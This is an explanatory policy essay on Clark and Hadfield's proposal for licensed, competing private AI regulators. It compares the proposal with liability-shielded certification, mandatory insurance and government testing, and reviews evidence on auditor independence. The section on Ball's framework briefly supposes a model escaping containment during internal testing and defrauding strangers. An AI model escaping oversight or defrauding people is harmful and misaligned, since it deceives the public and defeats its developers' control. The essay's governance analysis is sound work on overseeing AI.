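# Regulatory markets for AI safety: Clark and Hadfield's proposal for licensed private regulators

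## What Clark and Hadfield propose and how it would work

In a regulatory market, government sets the results that companies in an industry must achieve, licenses private regulators able to secure those results, and requires every company to hire one. Companies pay their regulators and may switch between them. Government focuses on overseeing the regulators.

Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark brought the idea to artificial intelligence. Hadfield is an economist and legal scholar at Johns Hopkins University. Clark worked at OpenAI when the two began writing together, and later co-founded its rival Anthropic. *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (Clark and Hadfield, 2020), first released as a preprint in December 2019, sketched the scheme and applied it to commercial drones. *Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2023) rebuilt the argument around the weaknesses of the AI laws then taking shape.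 A revised version, published under the same title in the law journal *Jurimetrics* (Hadfield and Clark, 2026), added a worked example on frontier models, the most capable AI systems of their day.

Clark and Hadfield both have ties to companies the scheme would regulate. Clark helped found one, and Hadfield was a senior policy advisor to OpenAI. Hadfield's academic CV (2026) also lists a post as senior advisor since 2025 at Fathom, an organization that promotes independent verification of AI.

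Hadfield developed the idea for regulation in general before it was applied to AI, in chapter 10, "Markets for rules", of a 2017 book (Hadfield, *Rules for a flat world*). *Superregulation*, a conference paper from the same year (Hadfield, 2017), contains the core of the idea, in which private regulators compete for clients and government regulates those regulators by approving them and judging them by results.

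### Why the authors want a new kind of regulator

Clark and Hadfield complained that public agencies work far more slowly than AI laboratories, on public budgets and with staff who mostly trained in the humanities and social sciences. As a rough comparison, they noted that in 2017 the US National Science Foundation, a main public funder of computer science, spent about $6 billion in total, while Alphabet, Google's parent company, spent $16.5 billion on research and development alone. In a 2021 podcast interview, Hear This Idea's *Gillian Hadfield on Regulatory Markets, Silly Rules, and why Humans Invented Law*, Hadfield said that nobody knows which laws to pass or how to write them, and that they would be out of date immediately.

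The familiar ways of regulating each have a drawback. Under command-and-control regulation, government writes detailed rules and punishes breaches, which requires knowledge it lacks. Outcome-based regulation asks less of government because it specifies only the result a company must achieve, but it lets each company decide how to get there. Under self-regulation, companies also set the goals, and voters cannot remove them for choosing badly.

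Hadfield and Clark use the term "technical deficit" for government's inability to turn public goals into workable technical requirements quickly enough, which leaves developers without a detailed statement of how their systems must perform. Canadian toy rules, by contrast, specify that a plush toy fails if its outer fabric, held at 45 degrees, catches fire within one second of touching a flame and the flame then travels 127 millimetres in seven seconds or less. Nobody has written anything comparable for a "fair" AI system, and more detail alone would not solve the problem, because fairness has many statistical measures and no system can satisfy them all.

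Their own article includes some evidence against a strong reading of this claim. China's standards administration moved quickly to set numerical tests for generative AI. A model must refuse at least 95% of the test questions it ought to refuse, and no more than 5% of those it ought to answer. So a state can set such numbers when it wants to. As the authors point out, it is unknown whether the numbers lead to good or affordable systems.

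Clark and Hadfield use the term "democratic deficit" for leaving value-laden choices about AI to private bodies that answer to no electorate. Western governments have mostly turned to standards organizations, such as the International Organization for Standardization, to try to fill the technical gap. The committees of these organizations consist largely of engineers employed by the companies that will adopt the standards. This kind of arrangement worked well enough for steam boilers in the nineteenth century because everybody shared the goal of preventing explosions. But how much unequal treatment a hiring system may produce is a political question that engineers have no special standing to settle.

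### The scheme step by step

The government first sets the outcomes that private regulators must achieve. An outcome can be a metric, such as a maximum accident rate for self-driving cars or a maximum rate at which a bank's system approves fraudulent transactions. It can also be a principle, such as maintaining public confidence in road safety. Hadfield and Clark consider the arrangement legitimate because public agencies, which voters can hold to account, choose these goals through their ordinary procedures, while private bodies work out only the methods. A principle like "public confidence" leaves much more room for dispute than an accident ceiling, because someone must later judge whether a regulator has maintained it.

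A private regulator, which may be a company or a nonprofit, then applies for a license in each jurisdiction where it wants to work. It has to show that its methods achieve the required outcome. For instance, an applicant that wants to regulate AI in hiring would have to show that its approach achieves nondiscrimination as the government defines it. A new applicant has no clients yet, so at this stage the government can only estimate what its system could achieve. The government licenses several regulators in each field because a market requires more than one.

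Clark and Hadfield use the term "targets" for the companies and other organizations whose conduct government wants to regulate. A target must hire a licensed regulator, but it may choose which one and may switch. The contract, together with a grant of authority from government, allows the regulator to impose requirements and collect fines. Because the private regulator writes the rules, its role is much broader than that of an ordinary auditor, who checks a company against rules that somebody else wrote.

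A private regulator may use technology instead of written rules. A regulator of self-driving cars might demand access to the vehicles' data, use machine learning to spot behavior that raises the risk of accidents, and then order a risk assessment or alter the car company's algorithms itself. A regulator of banks might prescribe mathematical techniques for protecting customers' data. Clark and Hadfield call such tools regulatory technology, and the main reason for having a market is to get investors and engineers to build them. In 2019 they imagined OpenAI's safety team leaving to become a start-up that proved its methods to governments and sold them to AI companies. They also expected companies to share data more freely with a commercial regulator, under contract, than with the state.

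The government then audits the regulators' results. For self-driving cars, it would track accidents and congestion and work out how far a particular regulator was to blame if either was too high. For banks, it could check random samples of transactions from one regulator's clients for money laundering. It can suspend, revoke or attach conditions to the license of a regulator that falls short. Clark and Hadfield see this as more efficient, because an agency that would otherwise oversee perhaps 1,000 companies could concentrate on five or ten regulators. But each audit is harder than an ordinary inspection, since the agency has to trace an accident rate back to a regulator's methods. Clark and Hadfield accept that the government would still need its own technical experts.

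The most unusual part of the design is that regulators compete on cost and efficiency, not on how well they serve the public, because every license-holder must already achieve the outcome that government has set. Suppose the outcome is a ceiling on accidents, and one regulator keeps its clients under it with months of manual review while another does so with a cheap automatic monitor. Clients will tend to switch to the second. The public loses nothing, since accidents stay under the ceiling either way, and the first regulator now has a reason to invent something better. But if government measures accidents badly, competition rewards whichever regulator demands least of its clients, so the whole design depends on good measurement.

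In an earlier essay for the American Academy of Arts and Sciences about markets for legal rules in general, Hadfield had providers compete on quality as well as cost. The AI version drops competition on quality, plausibly because most of the people a lax AI regulator would harm have no part in choosing it, whereas two firms that choose a set of contract rules bear the results themselves.

The separation is not complete even in the AI papers. In the drone example, Clark and Hadfield suggested that regulators might publish figures to show that they had improved safety more than their competitors, and that government might reward advances with a period of exclusive access to a share of the market. Unlike competition on cost, this competition on quality would give a regulator some reason to exceed the licensed minimum.

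For this to work, government must keep regulators honest and the market competitive. It might cap the share of clients that any one regulator can hold, or require a regulator to hand over a departing client's test sets and results so that the client can switch easily. Revocation also depends on competition, because a threat to close a regulator is not very convincing if its clients have nowhere else to go.

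### Red-teaming frontier models for bioweapon risk

The 2026 article works through the example of red-teaming in some detail. Red-teaming means attacking a system on purpose to find its weaknesses before somebody hostile does. AI companies already do this and pay outsiders to help. In 2023, for example, Anthropic hired the consulting firm Gryphon Scientific to examine whether its models could speed up work on biological weapons. Hadfield and Clark chose red-teaming because the service exists and has willing buyers. In their view, it lacks public control over what counts as a good enough result.

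The government would first announce when it expects to license independent red-teaming companies. It would also announce a date by which every developer of a frontier model, open-source or closed, must have a paid contract with one of them.

The authors propose basing the license on a principle, since it is too early to know which numbers to require. A red-teaming company's work must warrant "high confidence" that a model can withstand state-of-the-art attempts to make it more useful to non-state actors who want to produce toxins for bioterrorism. A group of experts would act as the licensing agency and decide what "high confidence" and "state-of-the-art" mean in practice. The group would give early guidance to prospective applicants and rule on the first batch of applications. It would then re-examine license-holders, fairly often at first, and add firmer criteria or metrics as it learned.

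Clark and Hadfield expect the mandate to attract funding. Nonprofit groups that now test models, such as METR and Apollo Research, would either receive much larger donations or be replaced by investor-backed companies.

The outcome in this example is hard to measure because government cannot count the attacks that a well-tested model failed to assist, the way it can count road accidents. The expert group therefore ends up judging how good the tests are, which takes a lot of technical skill. Clark and Hadfield also say little about what happens when a model fails. Under the general scheme the regulator could impose requirements or fines, but a statute would have to settle whether it could delay a release.

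### Seven regulators and three countries

The other worked example concerns cross-border trade. Companies that sell facial recognition must show that it works comparably well for different demographic groups, and seven private regulators offer to supervise them. The regulators use three methods between them, and governments disagree about which to trust. Country A licenses all seven regulators. Country B licenses Regulators 1 to 6 because it doubts the human panels that Regulator 7 relies on. Country C licenses Regulators 4 to 7 because it doubts that checking the training data in advance is enough.

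| Regulator hired | Method | Markets the company can enter |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2 or 3 | Audits of the training data | A and B |
| 4, 5 or 6 | Statistical tests on samples of the system in operation | A, B and C |
| 7 | Human panels, like juries, that judge test cases | A and C |
| 7 and 6 together | Panels and statistical tests | A, B and C |

A company that hires Regulator 1 can sell in A and B without preparing for statistical tests or panels. It may still have to meet a different demographic target in each country, but it faces only one kind of audit. A company that hires Regulator 4 can sell in all three countries. A company that prefers Regulator 7 must either give up B or, if B is lucrative enough, pay for Regulator 6 as well. Hadfield and Clark's diagram of the example uses Canada, Japan and the United Arab Emirates for A, B and C.

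The proposal aims to provide most of the benefit of harmonized rules without requiring governments to agree on any. An attempt to harmonize medical device regulation began in 1992 and failed after about twenty years, largely because countries could not coordinate the necessary changes in their laws. Under the proposal, each country would keep its own goals and could change its list of licensed regulators whenever it liked. A poorer country could rely on scrutiny that richer ones had already carried out. If every country did that, nobody would do the scrutiny, and Hadfield and Clark warned in 2023 that governments as a whole might invest too little in oversight.

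In Clark and Hadfield's example, Regulator 6 is licensed in all three countries. A company that has hired it to enter B no longer needs Regulator 7 to reach A or C, and would keep Regulator 7 only if panels happened to suit its product. Regulators 4 and 5 are also licensed in all three countries, so the other four regulators can survive only by being cheaper or easier to work with. Clark and Hadfield don't discuss this effect, which may be the market working as intended but may also reduce the seven regulators to three.

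### What changed between the versions

The 2019 paper contains neither of these examples. Its prototype dealt with adversarial attacks, in which someone makes small, deliberate changes to an input so that an AI model misreads it. In the best-known demonstration, a classifier mistakes a panda for a gibbon after a change to the image that is too slight to matter to a person. A commercial drone that uses such a model to steer could misread its surroundings in the same way.

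Clark and Hadfield imagined a national aviation agency, or even a city, licensing regulators based on measures such as how often attacks succeed against drones in use. San Francisco could accept a license that Los Angeles had granted. The regulators would help drone companies train more robust models, and would test those models against a secret set of attack types. Training a model to resist attacks was expensive and could make the drone worse at its job, so a regulator that reduced the expense or the loss of performance, while still passing the government's tests, would win clients. Licenses would start narrow, perhaps covering one class of model, and a regulator that wanted more business would have to persuade the government to widen its license.

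The paper proposes two ways to start the market. A government could create a new oversight body and pass a law establishing the market, probably after a pilot. If legislators did nothing, drone makers and their suppliers could instead form a voluntary consortium to stand in for the government. The consortium would set criteria and authorize regulators, possibly including its members' internal teams under rules on independence, and would plan from the start to hand its role to a public agency. This second path begins as self-regulation, which the paper criticizes for lacking political accountability. It differs only in the promised handover, which the consortium could delay for a long time.

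By April 2023, Hadfield and Clark had dropped the drone prototype and based their case on what they called the technical and democratic deficits. The 2023 text already included the full seven-regulator example. Its description of targets, licenses and switching had barely changed since 2019, and some passages are almost word for word the same. It also argued that AI disrupts existing regulation as well as adding new dangers. For example, a system built to evaluate medical devices that stay the same doesn't work for a device that keeps learning after approval.

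The 2026 article keeps that framework but defines the deficits more explicitly and adds a section on China and the bioweapon example. Hadfield and Clark are also more open about some of the limits, now stating that the model cannot supply the political will to regulate where a government has none. The process also starts differently. In the 2019 version, drone companies could organize themselves and wait for a public agency to take over, whereas the 2026 version sets a deadline for frontier developers to sign a contract.

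## The main positions on private regulators for AI

Clark and Hadfield's proposal has three main alternatives. One would make private certification voluntary and reward it with protection from lawsuits. Another would require AI developers to buy liability insurance, so that insurers check them. The third would have the government test AI systems itself.

### Mandatory licensed regulators

The main argument for a compulsory market is that it would attract investment in regulation. Hadfield and Clark point out that society invests billions in making AI more capable and very little in tools for governing it. They cite a 2024 estimate from Georgetown University that only 2% of AI research concerned safety. If the law required every AI company to hire a regulator, regulators would have customers and investors would have a reason to fund them. Venture capitalists could back several competing methods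 and accept that some would fail, a risk that public agencies are badly placed to take. Engineers who know how the systems work could leave AI companies to start their own regulators.

Private AI regulators have a partial precedent in finance. After the 2008 crisis, governments required banks to do far more reporting and stress testing, and private firms built software to automate the work. A legal duty can therefore create an industry, but that software mostly turned existing rules into code, and a private AI regulator would also have to work out the rules.

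One alternative is to give the money to government testers, such as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a unit of the US Commerce Department. In a Washington Examiner opinion piece, *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate* (2026), Hadfield argued that CAISI cannot run the tests because they don't exist yet. Red teams learn a great deal about a model, but nobody can say when they have tested it enough to call it safe. The strongest independent work comes from small groups that depend on whatever access they can negotiate with developers. As an example of the result, Hadfield cited a dispute over Anthropic's Fable 5. Days after its launch, the federal government ordered the company to cut off access, citing national security. Anthropic disputed the danger, and no neutral body could settle the matter.

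Missing tests are a good reason to spend more on measurement, but a weaker reason to do so through a market, since government could also fund the research with grants or prizes. Hadfield and Clark respond that publicly employed engineers lack the incentives to invent new regulatory technology, but they mostly assert this rather than demonstrate it.

Hadfield accepts voluntary certification for serious but everyday harms, such as chatbots that might steer a teenager toward self-harm. Hadfield considers catastrophic risks too consequential for certification to be optional.

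Hadfield and Clark also want governments to stop relying on standards bodies. Their main example is ISO/IEC 42001, the International Organization for Standardization's standard for managing AI. It requires a company to adopt an AI policy, choose objectives such as fairness, assess the effects on people and keep records. A company can meet these requirements and still decide for itself how fair its system needs to be. The public also cannot easily inspect such standards. Hadfield and Clark paid about $2,500 for fourteen of them, under a license that forbade sharing.

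Their deeper complaint is that standards bodies lack the democratic authority to settle questions of value. ISO's report on bias lists statistical measures of it, but in the rest of the economy judges, juries and specialist regulators decide what counts as discrimination. Competition between standards bodies might produce more detailed guidance, but it would not give any of them that authority.

The complaint about vagueness is the weaker of the two. Hadfield and Clark note that a private standards body wrote a detailed specification for aircraft software, which US regulators accept as a way of complying with safety rules. They trace the vagueness of AI standards partly to the underlying laws, which require companies to manage risk, so the committees write management procedures. If a legislature set a numerical limit, ISO might produce a usable standard as well. Better drafting would not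 resolve the complaint about values. But that complaint also applies to private regulators if government gives them a loose goal, such as preventing "unjustifiable" disparities in hiring, and leaves them to interpret it.

Hadfield and Clark expect their cross-border market to work even between rivals, since the United States and China could each license only the regulators that met their own goals. A global market would also support more regulators than a national one, which matters when there are few companies to regulate. A market shared by rivals is more plausible for facial recognition than for frontier models. The US government would probably be alarmed if a regulator with deep access to an American company's most capable model also needed the Chinese government's approval.

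### Voluntary certification with a liability shield

*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) keeps the competing private regulators but lets developers decide whether to use them. Dean Ball, a policy analyst who was then a fellow at Fathom, names Hadfield and Clark's work as one of the largest inspirations for the plan. Fathom has since turned the plan into model legislation.

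A government commission would license private bodies, which would publish safety and security standards and audit participating developers once a year. Certification would protect a developer from tort lawsuits (claims for damages by injured people) when somebody else misused its model, unless the developer had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent. Developers would remain liable for harm they themselves caused, for example if a model escaped during internal testing and defrauded strangers. Civil rights and consumer protection law would still apply in full.

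Ball prefers rewarding certification to requiring it, partly because developers would then join only if they found the scheme worthwhile. A developer that found every certifier too burdensome could stay out and face the risk of lawsuits, as it does now. Certifiers would therefore compete with the existing legal system as well as with each other.

Ball also thinks lawsuits are a poor way to govern the misuse of AI. Fraud victims cannot sue the phone company just because the fraudster used a phone, and Ball sees AI as the same kind of basic technology. Courts usually ask whether a company could reasonably have foreseen a harm, but almost everything people do involves intelligence, so this test would put no obvious limit on AI companies' liability. Judges and juries without expertise would write the first real safety standards, in whichever cases happened to reach them. Plaintiffs would tend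 to pursue the richest company instead of the most blameworthy one. Lawsuits are also an expensive way to compensate people, since victims receive roughly half of the money awarded, compared with an estimated 85% under the US program for vaccine injuries.

The comparison with utilities partly weakens Ball's argument. Ball acknowledges that many of those industries are among the most heavily regulated in America. Their protection comes with mandatory rules, whereas an AI developer could refuse Ball's rules and remain exposed to lawsuits. An AI developer can also monitor how people use its model and block dangerous requests, which a power company cannot do.

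Critics object that the shield would weaken developers' incentive to reduce risk and make it harder for victims to recover damages. The law professor Gabriel Weil argues in *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* (2026) that a developer that fears lawsuits has reason to reduce risk by any cost-effective means, while a shielded developer has reason to do only what earns the shield. If a certifier's checklist omits a cheap and useful precaution, the shielded developer loses little by skipping it. A person defrauded by a criminal using a certified model could recover from the developer only by proving serious misconduct, and the criminal may be impossible to find. The consumer group Public Citizen (2025) opposed broad immunity for AI developers in testimony to a House committee. The Center for Democracy and Technology warns more generally in *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right*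 that a badly built system of outside assessment could protect AI companies more than people.

Ball offers weaker versions of the shield. It could cover only incidents below a certain size, such as $500 million in property damage. Or the law could presume that a certified developer had taken reasonable care and let a plaintiff try to prove otherwise. This presumption would preserve much more of the pressure from lawsuits, but Ball expects some companies would then decline to join.

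Ball would tie developers' legal protection to their certifier's license, to stop them from choosing the most lenient certifier. If a certifier negligently overlooked one client's failings, the commission could revoke its license, and all its clients would lose their protection at once. This would give a careful company a reason to avoid a lax certifier. It might also make the commission reluctant to act, since revocation could expose several leading developers to lawsuits over one company's mistake.

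A less obvious difference from Hadfield and Clark's proposal is who sets the goals. In their proposal, the government chooses the outcomes before it licenses any private regulators. Ball's commission would mainly judge whether applicants were technically capable, and lawmakers might add specific targets later, once they had data on real harms. Until then, the private bodies would largely decide what counted as safe enough, which is the democratic deficit that Hadfield and Clark set out to fix.

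### Mandatory liability insurance

Weil agrees that private experts can judge AI developers better than government can, but wants those experts to work for insurers. Under most current proposals, developers choose and pay the independent verification organizations (IVOs) that certify them, so an IVO that depends on repeat business has a reason to be lenient. Other people bear most of the loss when an IVO is wrong, whereas an insurer that underestimates the danger has to pay the claims.

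Supporters of private certification often cite Underwriters Laboratories, a company whose mark appears on billions of products. Weil thinks its history supports insurance instead. Fire insurers backed the laboratory at its start in 1894 because they lost money when faulty electrical equipment burned buildings down. Manufacturers pay for its tests today, but their customers demand safe products because they are usually the people a faulty one would hurt. A cyberattack by a rogue AI model, however, might harm neither the developer nor its customers.

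Weil would require developers to carry a minimum amount of liability insurance. Insurers could hire the specialists who would otherwise work for an IVO, charge more for models that are hard to evaluate, and require developers to fix problems to keep their coverage. Annual policies would cover a developer's whole business. A big change, such as a new frontier training run or the public release of a model's weights, would trigger a new assessment.

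The plan depends on liability. Weil and Arnold (2025) argue in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* that insurance is unlikely to make companies pay for the harm they cause others unless the people harmed can sue. Ball's liability shield would therefore remove the insurer's reason to worry about misuse.

Even with full liability, an insurer wants to reduce its payouts, which is not quite the same as reducing harm. In a blog post at the Institute for Law & AI, an employee of an AI insurance start-up asks whether insurers will spread good safety practices or merely help their clients escape liability through legal maneuvers. Pricing is also difficult. *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, calls for a federal database of AI incidents because insurers lack figures on how often losses occur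 and how large they are. Weil replies that insurers covered satellites and nuclear reactors before either had a record of losses.

The biggest weakness is that some losses are too large for any insurer to pay. COVID-19 cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion, and Weil accepts that an AI catastrophe could cost as much or more. As an invented example, suppose a model has a one in 10,000 chance each year of causing a $16 trillion loss, and its insurer has $10 billion. The expected harm is $1.6 billion a year, but the insurer can lose at most $10 billion, so its own expected loss is only $1 million a year. Competition would push the premium for that risk toward the smaller number, which is 1,600 times too low. Weil concedes that for extreme risks, an insurer has no more at stake than a paid auditor.

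Several proposals would increase the money available to pay for a catastrophe. Weil suggests requiring all frontier developers to share the cost of a catastrophe caused by any one of them, as US nuclear operators do, and having government cover some of the rest. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* proposes catastrophe bonds, whose buyers put up money in advance and earn regular payments for accepting the risk of losing it. Trout (2024) proposes that government insure developers directly and charge them according to their risk, but notes that governments couldn't pay for an existential disaster either.

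Weil also argues that precautions that prevent ordinary losses, such as strong containment and protection against model theft, mostly reduce extreme risks too. That seems right, but an insurer would demand only as much containment as its own exposure justified. It might pay for very little testing against a danger like engineered pandemics, where nearly all of the expected harm is more than its capital could cover.

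Weil would therefore make insurers disclose their risk assessments, hold them liable for false ones, and keep public oversight of the risks that premiums don't reflect. Weil says government could supervise insurers without AI expertise, by setting minimum cover and checking that they are solvent. But government would still need that expertise for the worst risks, which weakens one of the plan's main attractions.

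### Government testing without private regulators

Other politicians and campaigners want public officials to do the checking. The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, a U.S. Senate bill from Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, would apply to developers of any system trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. These developers would have to give the Department of Energy their code, training data and model weights on request. The department would run classified tests, with red teams as skilled as sophisticated attackers. A developer that deployed a model without taking part would face a fine of at least $1 million a day.

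The argument for this is partly about accountability. In a press release from Senator Hawley's office, *Hawley, Blumenthal Introduce Bipartisan AI Evaluation Legislation to Put Americans First* (2025), the bill's sponsors complained that AI's risks were growing "unchecked and underreported". Their bill would give Congress evidence gathered by the government itself, along with yearly recommendations for permanent oversight. Officials who misjudged a model would answer to elected politicians and would have no client to please. Two years earlier, the Electronic Privacy Information Center, AI Now and Accountable Tech had similarly urged government to do more to rein in technology companies, CyberScoop reported. Their plan, "Zero Trust AI Governance", came soon after the largest AI companies had made voluntary safety commitments.

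The bill is less like a licensing system than it sounds, because it requires developers to take part in the tests but sets no pass mark. A model could do badly and still go on sale. Standards and licenses might follow if Congress adopted the department's recommendations. The bill also calls for some independent third-party assessments where feasible, so its sponsors evidently see some use for outside assessors.

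Another argument for public regulation is that agencies can keep their own specialists and use secret information that private testers may never see. Ball, who opposes a central regulator, concedes that the British and American AI safety institutes had by most accounts hired capable people. Private regulators would not remove the need for such staff. According to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026), J.B. Branch of Public Citizen said a federal bill that relies on IVOs is "just words on paper" without federal workers to enforce it.

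Ball's case against a central regulator is mainly political. Lawyers, doctors, teachers and media companies have reasons to fear AI, and a single agency would give them one place to lobby for rules that protect their jobs. Congress might also underfund the agency. Ball points to the Bureau of Industry and Security, which enforces US limits on chip exports. Both parties support its work, but it lacks adequate funds and relies on outdated computer systems.

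A president could also misuse an agency or abandon its work. Gadinis (2026), in *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, rejects a regulator under White House control and calls for independent standard-setting and auditing. Recent history gives this worry some support. A 2023 executive order required the Energy Department to develop tests for AI's nuclear, chemical and biological dangers, and the next administration rescinded it in January 2025. But the same government would license private regulators, so a president who wanted weak oversight could appoint lenient people to license them.

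### Industry objections to compulsory audits

Some technology companies dislike mandatory audits, regardless of who conducts them. The draft of the Great American AI Act, a House proposal from June 2026, would have required large developers to be audited by licensed IVOs. Patrick Hedger of NetChoice, a technology industry group, told the Washington Examiner that the bill's "aggressive auditing regime" and data-sharing rules could put entrepreneurs' trade secrets and private records at risk.

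"Entrepreneurs" is an odd word here, because the requirements applied only to frontier developers with more than $500 million in revenue. The worry about secrets is more serious. A useful audit may require access to unreleased models and details of their safeguards, and each outside organization that holds this material is another place it could be stolen from.

Clark and Hadfield expected companies to trust a commercial regulator with their data more than they trust the state. Ball similarly argues that companies fear an aggressive agency would use the information against them. NetChoice's reaction suggests that private auditors reduce companies' resistance less than hoped, at least when the law makes the auditors compulsory. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI Action, a safety group, thought that going without the IVOs was riskier than having them.

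### The questions that divide them

| | Who chooses and pays the checker | Is it compulsory? | What the checker loses by being wrong | What government must judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mandatory private regulators | The developer | Yes | Its license | Whether regulators achieve the required outcomes |
| Voluntary certification | The developer | No | Its license, and its clients' legal protection | Whether certifiers are competent and diligent |
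| Mandatory insurance | The developer | Yes | Money, up to the insurer's capital | Insurers' finances, and the risks they can't cover |
| Government testing | Government | Yes | Public and political trust | The AI systems themselves |

In all three private schemes, the developer chooses who checks it, even when the checker is an insurer. Weil proposes making leniency expensive. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* instead proposes a central body to accredit and fund assessors. Hadfield and Clark could adopt something similar, but if the clearinghouse also assigned assessors to companies, it would weaken the competition for clients that is supposed to drive innovation.

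Compulsory participation is easy to combine with insurance. Weil thinks Congress could add an insurance requirement to a bill that already mandates IVOs, and CSIS recommends licensing IVOs alongside measures to help insurers. Ball's liability shield is harder to combine with either, because it removes the liability that insurers would price and depends on voluntary participation.

Proposals differ more sharply on what penalties IVOs should face for failing at their job. The draft Great American AI Act would have given IVOs themselves a liability shield, according to the privacy professionals' association IAPP. That might encourage more of them to enter the market, but it removes the financial penalty that Weil considers essential and leaves the loss of a license as the main penalty.

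That threat is credible only if the government can tell good checks from bad ones. Weil argues that a government able to do this would have much less need for private verifiers. The objection is weak for self-driving cars, because an agency can count crashes, but much stronger for AI-assisted bioterrorism, because officials judging the tests would need much of the expertise that the private regulators were meant to supply.

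## Would private regulators be independent, competitive and able to measure safety?

Clark and Hadfield were among the first to warn that private regulators might be too lenient with their clients. In 2019 they compared their scheme with four existing arrangements in which private bodies do regulatory work. Two of these had ended in disaster, while the other two looked promising.

### Regulators that depend on the companies they check

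Credit rating agencies grade bonds by how likely the borrower is to repay. When John Moody began grading railroad bonds in 1909, investors paid for the ratings. In the 1930s US regulators started to rely on them, for example by forbidding banks to buy low-rated securities. In the 1970s the agencies began charging the companies that issued the bonds. Many banks and pension funds could buy only well-rated bonds, so an issuer needed a good rating from the agency it was paying in order to sell to them.

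No government body checked the credit rating agencies' ratings. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) recognized a group of approved agencies in 1973 but set up no oversight of them and shielded them from lawsuits over inaccurate ratings. A 2006 law gave the SEC more power over the agencies but barred it from regulating their methods. In 2008, whole classes of mortgage securities suddenly fell from the top rating to junk.

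Clark and Hadfield conclude that without strong oversight, private regulators might compete only by lowering their standards. They cite research on the credit rating agency S&P, which recovered from damage to its reputation by rating securities more generously than its rivals. They also point out that so many financial rules refer to the agencies' ratings that a threat to withdraw an agency's approval is hard to believe. An AI regulator that oversaw half an industry would be similarly hard to shut down.

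The other failure was at Boeing. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) lets aircraft manufacturers' own employees do much of the work of certifying planes. Before 2004 these employees reported directly to the FAA, but under a later system the company manages them. Two of Boeing's 737 MAX airliners crashed in 2018 and 2019 because of new flight software that Boeing had documented poorly. According to press reports, people inside Boeing had noticed safety problems, but their managers discouraged them from reporting what they found. The FAA also provided little oversight. Government auditors found in 2015 that one inspector, responsible for nearly 400 people, had reviewed the work of only nine of them in a year.

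Clark and Hadfield think an independent company should have done this work, overseen by a properly funded FAA. They imagine a manufacturer's safety engineers leaving to form a start-up, where its managers could no longer order them to approve a plane quickly. This would have removed the most direct pressure on the engineers, but Boeing would probably have supplied much of the start-up's income because few companies build large airliners.

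Both failures had several causes, so it is hard to tell how much the source of the money mattered. A randomized trial in the Indian state of Gujarat provides better evidence. Since 1996, heavily polluting plants there have had to hire a private auditor every year to measure their emissions. The system had serious safeguards on paper. Auditors had to renew certification every two years, could audit the same plant for no more than three years in a row, and could lose certification for false reports. Yet plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit that typically cost around 40,000 rupees to do properly, so some auditors evidently weren't taking all the measurements.

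Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the state's pollution regulator to test a different system. They took 473 plants and randomly chose about half of them for a two-year trial with four changes:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees.
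- Independent engineers made unannounced visits to repeat 20% of the auditors' readings.
- In the second year, the more accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

Under the old system, 29% of audits falsely reported that a plant's pollution was within the legal limit, often only just within it. The new system reduced false reports by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. Average pollution also fell by 0.21 standard deviations, mostly at the dirtiest plants, which faced the harshest penalties. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time, and these firms reported more honestly under the new one, which gave them better incentives.

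Gujarat's regulator adopted random assignment of auditors in 2015, according to J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*. It also acted on the recommendation to set auditors' fees in advance, according to 3ie's *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India*.

Government could easily copy the repeat measurements and the accuracy bonuses, but random assignment at a fixed price would abolish the competition for clients that regulatory markets rely on. The trial tested all four changes as a package, so it can't show how well the repeat measurements and bonuses would work on their own. Duflo and colleagues suspect that repeat measurements do little by themselves, because an auditor known to be lenient still wins business. As a compromise, developers could choose their main regulator, and government could randomly assign another to recheck some of its findings.

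Hadfield and Clark rely on government's power to revoke licenses, and add that regulators would have a reason to expose rivals who cheat. Gujarat's auditors also had rivals and could lose their certification, but before the trial nobody systematically repeated their measurements. Hadfield and Clark blame the rating agency and Boeing failures mainly on poor government oversight, and accept that their own scheme would need well-funded oversight.

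### What government should pay regulators for

Government could also pay regulators on top of the fees they receive from clients. *Both Eyes Open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) uses a game theory model to compare two ways of doing this. A "bounty" pays a regulator only when it catches an unsafe company. A "vigilant" incentive pays the regulator unless government discovers that it missed an unsafe company.

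In the model, each regulator first decides whether to invest in good detection. In the main example, investing costs 1 unit per company and lets the regulator catch an unsafe company 60% of the time, while a regulator that doesn't invest catches none. Companies see their regulator's choice, then decide whether to develop AI carefully or cut corners to reach the market sooner. The interesting cases are those where companies would normally cut corners even though society would be better off if they didn't.

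With a government payment of 1.2 units, a regulator's expected profit per company is as follows.

| How companies behave | Bounty, good detection | Bounty, no detection | Vigilant, good detection | Vigilant, no detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful only if detection is good | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Always careful | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| Always careless | −0.28 | 0 | −0.57 | 0 |

The top row shows why bounties fail. A regulator with good detection deters companies from misbehaving, so it has nobody to catch and loses the 1 unit it spent. A bigger bounty wouldn't help, because the regulator would never collect it. Under the vigilant incentive, the same regulator keeps its 1.2 units and makes a profit of 0.2, while a regulator that didn't invest loses its payment.

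More generally, the vigilant payment must be larger than the extra cost of good detection divided by 1 − *p*², where *p* is the chance that a low-quality regulator catches an unsafe company. In the example *p* is zero, so any payment above 1 is enough.

Bova and colleagues then simulated 50 regulators and 50 companies that tend to copy their more successful peers. With bounties, regulators stopped investing and companies stayed careless. With vigilant incentives, many regulators invested and companies became much safer. The improvement was incomplete because once every company is careful, a regulator earns more by not investing (1.2 instead of 0.2), so regulators stop investing and some companies start cutting corners again.

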